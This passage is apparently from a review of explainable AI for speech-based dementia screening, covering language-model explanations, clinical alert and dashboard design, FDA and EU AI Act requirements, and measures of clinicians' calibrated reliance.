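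The design of the rating screen makes the finding less certain. Each neurologist saw Gemini's explanation, written from the correct label, above the trained model's explanation. When the trained model was wrong, the two texts would often have supported different diagnoses, and the contrast could have lowered the rating of the trained model's text. A physician in a clinic would have no such comparison. Cui and colleagues also report a difference only for relevance, so the recording apparently supported the statements in the text about as well when the classification was wrong as when it was right.

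In one of two published examples of wrong classifications, both translated from Chinese, a person with dementia-level scores described the Cookie Theft picture, which shows a mother, a girl, and a boy on a stool. The person mentioned a grandmother handing something to the son, and a pot spilling. The model classified the person as unimpaired. Its explanation quoted the mention of the grandmother as a description of the boy on the stool, and cited this as evidence that the person could "extract and describe key information".

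In the other example, an unimpaired person talked about retirement, walks in the park and playing the stock market, and finished with "that's it". The model classified this person as having MCI. According to its explanation, "that's it" might reflect mild difficulty in finding words, and expressions such as "old couple" were less formal than the speech of healthy people. Another unimpaired speaker, whom the model classified correctly, also finished with "That's it", at least in the English translation, but according to the explanation for that speaker, there was no obvious word-finding difficulty.

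An explanation of a correct classification can also contain mistakes. For a person with dementia-level scores who was naming animals, the explanation described a long pause after "cow, horse, sheep", followed by "what else". In the transcript, the speaker asks "what else?" after "Rabbits, sheep". The transcript was produced by speech recognition, so the error may be there instead. A physician would have to listen to the recording to check which is correct.

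Counting the references to pauses in all the NCMMSC-AD explanations would show how often the trained model invents them, because the pauses had been removed from those recordings. Gemini's prompt mentioned the removal but also listed halting speech as a possible sign of decline. The trained model then learned from NCMMSC-AD together with datasets that kept their pauses, so it could have learned to mention pauses where there were none. None of the four explanations that Cui and colleagues print comes from NCMMSC-AD. Two of them mention pauses, but both are for PUTH-AD recordings, which kept theirs.

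Another of their experiments shows that an explanation's style is a poor guide to its accuracy. They trained a version of the model only to write explanations, then used GPT-4o-mini to infer a diagnosis from each explanation. On the English recordings, which have two groups, 48% of these diagnoses were correct, about the same as chance. The table compares this version's explanations with the full model's, using two automatic measures of how closely they resembled Gemini's.

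| | Explanation-only version | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning (BERT-Score) | 0.778 | 0.772 |
| Share of Gemini's keywords that reappear | 0.666 | 0.697 |

An explanation can evidently use the right vocabulary and still support the wrong diagnosis. Developers who report only measures like these could easily overestimate how much their explanations would help a physician.

### Explanations with support from published research

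In *NeuroXVocal* (2025), Ntampakis, Diamantaras and colleagues tried to base explanations on the research literature. Their classifier uses acoustic features and embeddings of the speech and the transcript, and was correct for 68 of the 71 people in the ADReSSo test set. They produced the explanations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model.

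The explanations draw on a collection of ten papers on language and speech in dementia, split into sentences. The search query contains the predicted class, the speech measurements and the transcript. The software finds the five sentences closest to the query, and the language model FLAN-T5-XL uses them to write the explanation.

A physician can check a published finding, and giving the language model the sentences should make it less likely to invent facts about dementia. But the literature can show only that a sign is common in Alzheimer's disease, not that the classifier used that sign or that the disease caused it in this patient. Since the predicted class is part of the query, the search also favours sentences that fit the prediction. If a patient speaks slowly because of depression and the classifier predicts Alzheimer's disease, the software will probably find a sentence linking slow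 speech to Alzheimer's. It is unlikely to find one about depression, because all ten papers are about dementia or cognitive impairment.

Medical experts rated the explanations for 20 people, ten with Alzheimer's disease and ten without, on ten questions. These are six of the results:

| Question | Average, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| How clearly does the text justify the diagnosis? | 3.96 |
| How relevant are the signs it identifies? | 3.85 |
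| How useful is it for diagnosis? | 3.70 |
| How confident does it make the expert? | 3.63 |
| How likely are other experts to agree? | 3.56 |
| How misleading could it be? (lower is better) | 2.38 |

The averages that Shankar and colleagues give for usefulness and risk of misinterpretation also come from this evaluation alone.

Ntampakis and colleagues interpret the average rating of 2.38 as a minimal risk of misinterpretation. Their scale runs from 1 ("not misleading") to 5 ("highly misleading"), so the average is about a third of the way up, which is a considerable risk for a text meant to justify a diagnosis. The experts were also better placed than most readers to avoid being misled. Ntampakis and colleagues told the conference's reviewers that each case began by identifying the person's status, so the experts were judging whether the text fitted a diagnosis they already knew. The speech-language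 pathologists who rated Claude's explanations for Xu and colleagues also knew the diagnosis beforehand.

The article doesn't give the number of experts, but thanks the medical team of Magda Tsolaki, one of its authors, for the evaluation. If the 20 cases were typical of the test set, the classifier would have been wrong about only one of them. A reviewer asked for evidence that clinicians diagnose more patients correctly with the explanations than without them. In reply, the authors cited the experts' positive feedback and an invitation to try the system with patients, but gave no such comparison.

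Raters have also given high ratings to reports based on other kinds of data. *DiagnoLLM* (2025) describes Alzheimer's reports that a language model wrote from information such as age, blood tests and hours of sleep. Three raters with clinical training assessed 60 reports, half written for physicians and half for patients, and rated 94.2% of them actionable. In one case, the model gave an 80-year-old a 10% probability of Alzheimer's disease, and the report advised monitoring and lifestyle changes, which a reader could act on even if the probability were wrong.

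### Using the text to check a result

The main argument for written explanations is that they make claims a physician can verify. If the text mentions that a patient repeated "tiger", the physician can listen for it in the recording. Even a bad explanation can help. If it mentions a grandmother, a physician who knows the Cookie Theft picture would notice that there is no grandmother in it, and might then question the reassuring result. But to catch such an error, she would have to read the explanation of a negative result as carefully as the neurologists did, with the transcript and picture in front of her.

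The objection is that a language model can write a convincing explanation for whichever label it receives. Take the earlier invented description of the Cookie Theft picture:

> He's up on the, the thing there, and he's getting those, and the water's going all over.

A language model could explain either result:

| Label in the prompt | Invented explanation |
|---|---|
| Impaired | "The speaker replaces nouns with vague words ('thing', 'those') and repeats 'the', which suggests difficulty finding words." |
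| Unimpaired | "The speaker notices the boy's climbing and the overflowing water, and describes them in a logical order using complete clauses." |

Every observation about the speech in both explanations is accurate, so a physician could not tell which label was right by checking them against the recording. Each explanation leaves out the evidence for the other label.

Explanations help a physician judge whether a result is correct only if she finds them convincing more often when the result is correct than when it is wrong. In the earlier example of a clinic where 10% of patients are impaired, the test flags 260 people, of whom 80 (31%) are impaired. The percentages in the first two columns below are invented.

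| Correct flags with a convincing explanation | False alarms with a convincing explanation | Share of convincingly explained flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 57% |

In the second row, 72 impaired people and 144 unimpaired people have convincing explanations. A convincing explanation raises the probability of impairment by only about two percentage points, so a physician who became much more confident after reading one would be mistaken.

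Haghbin and colleagues left wrong predictions out of their evaluation, so it can help fill in only the first column. Ntampakis and colleagues' 20 cases probably included too few errors to fill in the second. Cui and colleagues found lower relevance ratings, which suggest that the columns differ for their model, but a difference in average ratings doesn't show how many false alarms a physician would catch.

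Researchers could test the objection directly by giving the language model the wrong label for some recordings and asking clinicians who don't know which labels are right to rate the explanations. None of the three teams reports doing this. Haghbin and colleagues would need to change only the prediction in their prompts. If clinicians gave similar ratings to explanations for right and wrong labels, physicians would have good reason not to treat the text as support for the score.

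Developers could also have the language model describe the patient's speech before it receives any prediction. The second stage of Haghbin and colleagues' system could work this way, because its features don't depend on the prediction. A physician who saw a high score beside a description of clear, varied and well-organised speech would have a reason to question the score. However, the description would no longer explain the score. Gemini's poor results without the label also suggest that the description might contain little information about the diagnosis, although specialised models may do better.

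*ADReasoner* (2026) instead trains a speech model, using reinforcement learning, to write its reasoning as part of the classification. The model was 81.1% accurate on test recordings from the Pitt Corpus. The second-best model in the comparison, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that also writes its reasoning, was 75.8% accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni was 75.2% accurate when trained only to classify, so learning to write reasoning made little difference to its accuracy. Better accuracy wouldn't establish that the reasoning is faithful. To test that, researchers could alter the written reasoning, for example by removing a claim about vague words, and see whether the model's classification changed.

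## Alerts, dashboards and the place of the result in the consultation

A clinician can receive a result as an alert during a visit, on a dashboard she opens when she chooses, or in a report sent before an appointment. The score and explanation may be the same in each case, but the time she has to examine them and the evidence she can compare them with will differ.

### Alert, dashboard or report

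| | Alert during a visit | Dashboard opened on request | Report before an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | The primary care physician, and possibly the patient beside her | Any clinician who looks for it | A physician deciding on a referral, or a specialist |
| When | While the patient is in the room | At any time, or never | Days or months after the recording |
| What the reader can check | The patient herself; the recording and transcript only if there is time to open them | The recording, transcript and earlier results, if the developer includes them | The same material, with more time but without the patient there to question |
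| What the reader must do next | Respond to the alert | Nothing, unless the clinic sets a rule | Decide whether to refer the patient, or how soon to see her |

An alert lets the physician follow up at once. If the software flags Ruth, her physician can ask about the bills she has paid twice, her hearing and her mood. But *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports that primary care visits last 20 minutes or less, compared with one to two hours at academic memory clinics. The MMSE usually takes 8 to 15 minutes, according to *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, so using it to follow up one alert could take half the visit.

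The number of alerts also matters. In a study published in *JAMA Neurology* in June 2026, Colonel, Becker and colleagues tested software that analyses the sound of ordinary conversation between patients and their primary care clinicians, so patients don't have to complete a set task. Psychiatric News' *Assessing Cognitive Status With Acoustics* reports a sample of 787 older adults with an average age of 67. Medical Dialogues' *Voice Analysis During Primary Care Visits May Help Detect Undiagnosed Cognitive Impairment* reports that, among patients the team had held back for testing, sensitivity was 68.2%, specificity was 63.6% and 30.4% of flagged patients were impaired.

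These figures imply that about 19% of the test patients were impaired. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would flag about 420, of whom about 130 would be impaired, and it would miss about 60 other impaired patients. At ten minutes each, testing the flagged patients would take 70 hours, compared with 167 hours for testing everyone. But a physician who gets alerts for four in ten of her older patients, and finds that most of the alerts are wrong, might start dismissing them without reading them.

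An alert may also be visible to the patient. One clinician in *The Speculative Future* said that when results are terrible, staff usually tell patients they did okay and explain the severity to their families. Even physicians who disagree with this practice need to see the result before the patient does if they want to choose their words.

A dashboard avoids the interruption, but the clinician has to decide to open it. A physician who already suspects impairment is the most likely to open it. If Ruth's physician thinks she is well because she chats easily, he has little reason to look, even though a correct high score would be most useful for a patient like her.

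A report gives the reader more time, but it may be out of date. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent* cites an average wait of more than a year for a memory clinic and projections of more than 40 months by 2027. A report made at referral could therefore describe how Ruth spoke a year earlier. The report should show the date of the recording as prominently as the score, and a clinic with a long queue would have good reason to repeat the test.

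### The WATCH-SS alert

*WATCH-SS* (Pugh, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Pennsylvania that would analyse a patient's speech during a primary care visit. Its detectors look for five signs: filler sounds such as "uh", repeated words, wrong words, vague words and delays. The system turns the detections into features, such as the number of fillers per word spoken, and a model made of many small decision trees combines the features into a prediction. On the ADReSS test set, its AUC was 0.80.

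A poster by Pugh and colleagues has a mock-up of the alert a physician would see:

| Element | On the mock-up | What it means | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Please screen for cognitive impairment" | The physician should give the patient a cognitive test | Which test, and whether to do it today |
| Explanation | The patient has signs of speech impairment "often seen" in people with MCI | The software found some of its five signs | Whether the cause is MCI, dementia or something else |
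| Risk score | 89th percentile for risk of MCI | The patient scored higher than most of a comparison group | Who is in the group |
| Cut-off | A mark labelled "At-Risk Cutoff" | A score beyond it counts as at risk | Its value, and the balance of missed cases and false alarms behind it |
| Contributing factors | Speech delays 60%, repetitive speech 45%, filler speech 25% | These signs contributed to the result | What the percentages measure |
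| Links | A full report, and Penn's guidance for clinicians | More detail is available | Whether a physician could read it during the visit |
| Buttons | Accept, Dismiss | The physician can agree or decline | What happens after she presses either one |

The heading is the best part of the alert because it recommends a sensible next step without suggesting a diagnosis. The explanation below it is harder to justify because the model was trained on ADReSS, which includes nobody diagnosed with MCI. A physician who reads "risk of MCI" could also conclude that the patient probably doesn't have dementia, although the model cannot distinguish the two conditions.

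A score at the 89th percentile is more alarming in some comparison groups than in others. In ADReSS, where half the people have Alzheimer's disease, a patient at that percentile would score higher than at least 78% of the people with the disease, since only 11% of the whole group could score above her. Among ordinary primary care patients, the same percentile would mean only that she was in the top 11%, along with many unimpaired people.

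The contributing factors add up to 130%, so they can't be shares of the score. The 60% for delays might be another percentile, in which case her pauses were only slightly longer than average. It might instead mean that 60% of her sentences contained a delay, which would be much more striking. A physician can't tell which is right. Each tree in the model uses only one feature, so the developers could calculate exact shares, as in logistic regression, and show those instead.

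The detectors vary widely in accuracy. Pugh and colleagues compared them with human annotations of the ADReSS test recordings. Annotators had marked fillers in 94% of the sentences that the simple keyword detector flagged for them. The figure was 56% for repeated words and only 3% for vague words. The delay detector's best F1 score was 35%. Some of the disagreement comes from the annotations, which have no fixed minimum length for a pause and mark only eight of the 590 test sentences as vague. Even so, if the full report highlighted everything the detectors found, a physician would see many ordinary sentences marked as vague speech.

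In the most important test, Pugh and colleagues used recordings of real clinic visits by 12 patients aged 50 or older whose health records mentioned cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or dementia, and 12 whose records did not. The AUC fell to 0.63, with a confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.83, so the result is compatible with chance. The poster gives the same AUC but describes 27 visits by patients aged 65 or older. Some of the comparison patients may have had undiagnosed impairment, which would make the model look worse than it was. But the researchers also used manual transcripts and cleaned the audio with professional editing software, which a clinic running the system during visits could not do.

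The article also gives an F1 score of 31.6% for these visits, from which it is possible to work out the number of missed cases:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all impaired people)

If this is the score for the impaired group, then with 12 impaired and 12 unimpaired people, the model must have flagged seven patients, three of them impaired (2 × 3 ÷ (7 + 12) = 31.6%). It would have missed the other nine impaired patients. With so few patients, the true detection rate could be much better, but a physician should not take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

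Pugh and colleagues think that patients' short, fragmented answers during a visit gave the model too little information. They plan to test open-ended prompts, such as asking the patient to describe a typical day. Such prompts would probably help, but the physician would then have to spend part of the visit collecting speech for a system meant to work in the background.

An "Accept" button on an alert could order a test, record that the physician agrees or simply close the window. A "Dismiss" button is even more ambiguous. A physician might press it because she disagrees, because the patient took the MoCA last month, because the patient refuses or because other patients are waiting. A clinic that counted every dismissal as distrust of the software would overestimate distrust.

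Pugh and colleagues tested the model but not the alert. An invented alternative shows how a developer could remove some of the ambiguity:

> **Consider a cognitive test.** Of every 100 patients flagged at this clinic, about 30 have cognitive impairment.
> Main reason: long pauses (play 2:14, play 5:40). Depression, hearing loss and tiredness can also cause these.
> Test today | Book a test | Already tested | Patient declines | Not needed

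The clinic would have to measure the 30 in its own patients. It would also learn from the last three buttons why physicians had not followed an alert.

### Dashboards and CognoSpeak's report to the GP

Chandler, Diaz-Asper and colleagues (2023), in *An explainable machine learning model of cognitive decline derived from speech*, built an early dashboard for examining the results of a speech-based model. They recorded 91 older people by telephone, of whom 29 were cognitively healthy, 32 had a form of MCI that mainly affects memory, and 30 had Alzheimer's disease. The model, a combination of decision trees, sorted people into these three groups with 75% accuracy. About one result in four would be wrong, so a clinician would need enough information on the screen to notice when a result did not fit the patient.

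Three of the dashboard's developers, Diaz-Asper, Chandler and Elvevåg, later wrote in *Cognitive Screening for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2024) that their work on it suggests specialists and primary care providers could adopt the technology with little extra training. But learning to operate a dashboard is much easier than learning to recognise a wrong result on it.

In *MindBridge*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent research tool they built, which interviews a person about their day. Its dashboard for researchers shows the whole dialogue in order, the features, the data quality and any missing measurements. The software leaves missing measurements out of the summary instead of counting them as zero. A doctor training in psychiatry assessed 11 families of features for the team and warned that depression can affect pauses and speech rhythm, so the tool includes that warning.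 The team left general acoustic characteristics out of the summary because these may reflect a person's age, race or income.

Gu and colleagues also showed ten members of the public three versions of a report about fictional people. One gave only a score, one divided it into five dimensions, and one explained the evidence and its limits before giving the score. Nine participants ranked the explanation-first version highest, and all ten thought the score-only version was the most likely to make people fixate and overreact. Even so, some participants drew conclusions about a person's overall cognitive ability from evidence about one short sample. The participants were not clinicians, and their preferences don't show which version would lead to better decisions. MindBridge is not ready for patients. Its best accuracy on recordings from DementiaBank was 70.3%, compared with 56.0% from always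 guessing the more common group.

CognoSpeak, from the University of Sheffield, would send its results to a general practitioner (GP). *CognoSpeak* (2025) describes a virtual agent on a phone or computer that asks about recent and distant memories, then gives fluency tasks and the Cookie Theft picture. The model had an F1 score of 0.873 for telling people with MCI or dementia from healthy volunteers. According to the University of Sheffield's *AI tool could speed up dementia diagnosis*, a GP would refer someone with memory complaints to the test, which the patient could take at home. After receiving the results, the GP would decide whether to refer the patient to a memory clinic.

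In an announcement from South Yorkshire ICB, the local health service board, the neurologist Dan Blackburn calls CognoSpeak a potential "game-changer" in how GPs choose whom to refer. That choice is harder than the one the model was tested on. Everyone the GP asks to use CognoSpeak will have memory complaints, and people whose complaints come from depression, poor sleep or worry may speak less like healthy volunteers. The GP would also be judging answers given at home. If the report included the recording, the GP could at least check whether a relative had been helping.

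### What clinicians ask for

Diaz-Asper and colleagues surveyed 51 American clinicians who specialise in dementia assessment. The survey described a hypothetical telephone service that would use AI to identify MCI, and 78.4% agreed they would use it. Only half thought their patients would use it, and 28% thought their patients would not. Over half said cost would influence their decision. More than 80% rated each of four qualities as important: how well patients tolerate the test, its reliability, its sensitivity and its specificity.

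When the survey asked clinicians which standard screening tests should appear beside the speech results, they named the MoCA most often (38.6%), followed by the MMSE (22.8%). A clinician who knows what a MoCA score of 23 means can use it to interpret an unfamiliar speech score. But the MoCA and a speech test can both underestimate the cognitive ability of someone who hears badly or is answering in a second language, so clinicians should not treat two low scores as independent evidence.

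The survey is weak evidence about demand. About 21.5% of the clinicians invited replied, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than those who did not. Diaz-Asper and colleagues acknowledge that their description of the service was vague enough for respondents to have imagined quite different tools. All the respondents were specialists rather than primary care physicians. Agreeing to use a hypothetical service is also easier than fitting a real one into a clinic.

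*The Speculative Future* goes into more detail but includes only five clinicians, from hospitals in Beijing and Tianjin. The other participants were 24 people aged 60 or older and seven family carers. The researchers interviewed them for 40 to 80 minutes each and showed them a video of people and software giving the same cognitive tests. The groups wanted different things from the results:

| | Older people and carers | Clinicians |
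|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | A short summary in plain language | Scores for each area of cognition, logs of the session and sometimes video |
| Diagnosis | Many wanted one immediately | The software should only advise seeing a doctor |
| Support during the test | Encouragement and second chances | Standard wording, because extra chances would distort the score |
| How often to test | From daily to only when symptoms appear | Every 6 to 12 months for people at risk |

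One clinician wanted video to see whether anyone nearby was prompting the patient. Another thought that getting information from the software before a visit would help her understand the patient's condition. Clinicians also wanted the software to account for poor hearing and eyesight, and asked for a quiet room. These requests concern the test conditions as much as the model, and a bar chart of features would not meet any of them. For example, a physician could tell from a few seconds of the recording that a patient had misheard the instructions, but a SHAP value would not show this even if it described the model faithfully.

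The two sets of preferences also suggest that developers should design separate screens for patients and clinicians. One older participant wanted to know only whether her score was "60, 70, or 80", but a clinician would need far more than that number to judge whether the result is right.

*Reimagining dementia screening* (2025) draws on more than 180 interviews by researchers at Penn State. The barriers they describe include a lack of time in primary care and learning effects in long-term care, where people who take the same test repeatedly remember parts of it. They see speech analysis as an inexpensive solution that fits existing American billing codes. The interviewees are by far the largest of the three groups, but they are stakeholders in general, and the interviews took place in a National Science Foundation programme that helps researchers find commercial uses for their work. The article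 is a perspective that argues for the technology, so it is mainly useful here for identifying problems that a speech test would have to solve.

### The FDA's criteria for decision support

In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, which had itself replaced guidance from 2022, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The guidance is not legally binding, but the exemption is part of a 2016 law. Software must meet all four of its criteria:

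1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-type test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It allows her to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Speech-based screening probably fails the first criterion. The FDA defines a signal acquisition system as one that measures something within, attached to or external to the body for a medical purpose. A microphone that records a patient's voice to look for cognitive impairment seems to fit. The agency's examples in this part of the guidance are heart tracings, genetic sequences and glucose monitors, so applying the definition to speech is an inference. But the FDA treats measuring the intervals in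 a heart tracing as a device function, and measuring the pauses in a voice recording is very similar.

In another example, from dementia care, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that uses a patient's diagnosis of cognitive impairment, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences to suggest a treatment plan to a clinician. If the software also analyses a brain scan, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The same would probably apply if it analysed the patient's voice.

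A test that gives a score directly to the public, such as the one on BrainGuide, would also fail the third criterion, because its recommendations don't go to a health care professional.

A developer therefore can't avoid device regulation by adding a better explanation to a speech-based score. The fourth criterion is still a useful standard for judging a display. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating in plain language the intended use, the patient population, the inputs the software needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review also lists data quality, the software's limitations and patient-specific information. In judging whether a clinician can review a recommendation independently, the agency will consider how automated the software is and whether the decision is urgent, according to a separate National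 Law Review article.

The WATCH-SS alert alone would fall short of this standard because it lists three signs in the patient's speech but omits the quality of the recording, the people in the training data and the AUC of 0.63 in real visits. The developers could put these in the full report. Deciding whether to test someone's memory is not medically urgent, but a physician with five minutes left may have no more chance to read that report than she would in an emergency.

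### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for displays and human oversight in high-risk systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before it goes on sale, as is usually the case for software that informs a diagnosis. A speech test sold to clinics for dementia screening would therefore probably be high-risk, but a prototype used only in research would not.

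Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. For a speech test, this could include its sensitivity for MCI as well as dementia, and its accuracy in each language.

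Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override a result. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. A physician can know about this bias and still follow a wrong score, so a developer who tries to meet the awareness requirement with a printed warning may not prevent such errors.

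A "Dismiss" button lets a physician override a false alarm, but when the software fails to flag an impaired patient, she sees no result to override. To oversee those cases, she would need the system to show that it had analysed the visit, how much usable speech it had recorded and how often it misses impaired people.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European clinic that buys a speech test before then will still be protected by medical device law, but if it wants the information described in Article 13, it should ask for it in the contract.

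## Whether clinicians' trust follows the model's accuracy

A clinician's oversight protects patients only if the clinician is more likely to reject the software's wrong results than its right ones. Accepting every result corrects none of the model's errors, and overriding results at random loses some of the benefit of an accurate model. A clinician's trust is calibrated if it is higher where the model is more accurate.

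### What a test needs

To test whether clinicians' trust follows the model's accuracy, researchers have to record each clinician's judgement before she sees the output. Usually, she studies the case, records a decision, sees the output and decides again. But people may defend an answer they have already given, so she may follow fewer wrong outputs than she would in a clinic, where an alert might appear before she has formed an opinion. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the output for some cases and not for others, but they then learn only its average effect, not which decisions it changed.

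Both judgements have to answer the same question, and it should be one that matters to the patient, such as whether to book a cognitive test. A rating of trust or confidence can't replace the second judgement.

The test also needs enough wrong outputs, because if every output is right, a physician who follows the software blindly gets a perfect score. The wrong outputs should include both missed cases and false alarms. To study trust as well as reliance, researchers can ask physicians to rate their trust after each output, then compare the ratings for right and wrong outputs. A single questionnaire at the end doesn't allow this comparison.

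### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Both use only cases where the clinician and the model initially disagree, because when they agree, the final decision doesn't show whether the clinician relied on the model or on her own judgment.

Relative AI reliance = times she switches to the model's right answer ÷ cases where she was wrong at first and the model was right

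Relative self-reliance = times she keeps her own right answer ÷ cases where she was right at first and the model was wrong

Suppose a physician judges 100 patients before and after seeing the model's output. The figures are invented.

| At first | Patients | What the physician does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Model right, physician wrong | 20 | Switches in 14 cases | 14 |
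| Model wrong, physician right | 15 | Holds firm in 9 cases | 9 |
| Both wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **83** |

Her relative AI reliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 15, or 60%. She judged 75 patients correctly before seeing the model's output and 83 afterwards, more than the model's 80. But she now misjudges six patients whom she had judged correctly, and her overall accuracy doesn't show these new errors because she corrected more errors than she made.

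Those six new mistakes may matter more than the 14 she corrected. Suppose that in all six she sends home an impaired patient she would otherwise have referred, and that each of the 14 corrections spares an unimpaired person an unnecessary test. For someone who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the new mistakes count as 24 and the corrections as 14, so the software has done more harm than good even though accuracy has risen by eight percentage points.

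Neither measure is enough alone. A physician who always followed the model would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero, and would be right about 80 patients. One who always ignored it would have the opposite scores and be right about 75. The physician in the example switches to the model's answer in 70% of the cases where she should and in 40% of those where she shouldn't. This 30-percentage-point gap is the evidence that her reliance follows the model's accuracy, because if the two rates were equal, she would be following the model as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

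A study of this size would measure the gap poorly. Nine out of 15 is compatible with a true relative self-reliance from about 36% to 80%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 92 cases in which the clinician was right and the model wrong. If such cases make up 15% of the total, the study would need more than 600 judgements, for example from 16 clinicians who each assess 40 patients. Researchers could manage with fewer judgements by including more patients whom the model gets wrong, but clinicians who notice many mistakes will probably trust the software less than they would in practice.

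### What the speech studies measured

Most studies that showed speech-based dementia tools to clinicians asked for their opinions. *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (Feng, 2024) measured trust during a diagnostic task, but the task concerned depression. To the team's knowledge, it was the first user study of health professionals working with a speech model for diagnosis. The table compares it with the dementia studies.

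| Study | Who took part | What it measured | Did they see wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghbin and colleagues | Two physicians; five other clinicians | Judgements of written reports; usability | Not in the physicians' review |
| Cui and colleagues | Five neurologists | Relevance of explanations and their match with the recording | Yes |
| Ntampakis and colleagues | Medical experts | Clarity, usefulness and the experts' stated confidence | Probably very few |
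| Xu and colleagues | Eight speech-language pathologists | Agreement with a language model's scores | Yes, some scores |
| *MemoCare* | Four clinicians, all co-authors | Ratings of the app | No, the responses were mock ones |
| Diaz-Asper and colleagues | 51 dementia specialists | Willingness to use a hypothetical service | No outputs |
| *The Speculative Future* | Five clinicians, with patients and carers | Attitudes, in interviews | No, they watched a video |
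| Feng (depression) | Ten students | Trust, confidence, workload and usability | No |

None of these studies recorded a clinician's decision about a patient both before and after seeing the model's output, so none can provide either measure of reliance. Cui and colleagues came closest to testing whether clinicians recognise errors, since their neurologists gave lower relevance ratings to explanations of wrong classifications. But a physician who gives an explanation a lower rating might still follow the result.

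### Trust ratings and agreement with the model

Feng tested a model that estimates the probability of depression from how people pronounce vowels. The ten participants were students aged 21 to 35. Nine were doctoral students, and six studied clinical psychology. Each listened to four recorded interviews, judged whether each speaker had depression, and rated their confidence in that judgment. One group had only the recordings and subtitles. A second also saw the model's estimate. A third saw the estimate with explanations: how much each utterance contributed, and a spectrogram with the most influential parts highlighted.

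| | Recording only (3 people) | With the probability (3 people) | With explanations too (4 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in their own decision | Higher | Lowest | Higher |
| Trust, rated after each recording | – | Higher | Lower |
| Trust, in the final questionnaire | – | Lower | Higher |

The two trust ratings show opposite results. Feng concludes that more explanation increases trust, but only the final questionnaire supports this. Feng suggests that people need time to trust a complicated display. Chance could explain the results just as well, because one unusually trusting person considerably changes the average in a group of three or four. The study was too small for statistical tests.

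The pilot also can't show whether trust was calibrated. For all four recordings, the model's output was consistent with the speaker's score on a depression questionnaire, so the participants never had a good reason to distrust it. Wrong outputs would have been easy to find, since the model's average F1 score on the collection the recordings came from was only 0.65. The participants also decided whether each speaker had depression, but the article doesn't report how many of these decisions were right.

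One participant found it odd that the probability of depression was about 0.65 while a speaker was talking about something positive. Her doubt was reasonable, but people with depression can describe pleasant events in a flat voice, which this kind of model should detect. If she had rejected the result for that reason, she might have been under-relying on it. Some other participants said they would check the result against the standard diagnostic criteria, and some found the spectrogram hard to use.

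For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic. During the interviews, the psychologists tried out a model on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaires and personal details, not speech, to choose among treatments for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. For each treatment, the screen shows a probability and a shape whose width represents the model's uncertainty. The psychologists often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly.

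The model was particularly helpful for one patient, who feared bridges and heights but had low questionnaire totals. Several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The explanation highlighted an answer they had overlooked, in which he reported having a phobia. In a study that recorded decisions, a change of mind after seeing this explanation would have counted as correct reliance.

The psychologists' trust depended largely on whether the model agreed with them. One trusted it more after several cases because it had reached the same conclusions as she had, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well." Another disagreed with part of an explanation but said "that doesn't make me trust the model less." Kelly and colleagues had not given the participants any accuracy figures, so whatever trust they had formed without that evidence. One psychologist said, "I don't know how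 reliable or valid the model is," but still thought it would improve on the clinic's current system. Several wanted evidence of accuracy before using the model in practice.

Agreement with the clinic's psychologists is especially weak evidence of this model's accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues trained it on the treatments those psychologists had chosen. Its agreement showed that it had learned to imitate their decisions, possibly including their mistakes.

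If a clinician judged a model by whether it agreed with her, her trust would depend on her own opinion rather than the model's accuracy, even if the model was trained on reliable diagnoses. The physician in the 100-patient example disagrees with the model about 35 patients, and the model is right about 20 of them. If she takes each disagreement as a sign that the model is unreliable, she will trust it less because of the 20 patients it could have helped her with, and more because of the five patients about whom they are both wrong.

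The psychologists were willing to rely on the model to send clear cases on to an interview, provided that it took account of suicide risk, but one objected to letting it reject anyone. If the same rule applied to speech-based dementia screening, clinicians could add a cognitive test because of a high score but could never cancel one because of a low score. Under that rule, Ruth, the retired bookkeeper whose physician dropped his plan for a longer test after a low score, would still have had the test.

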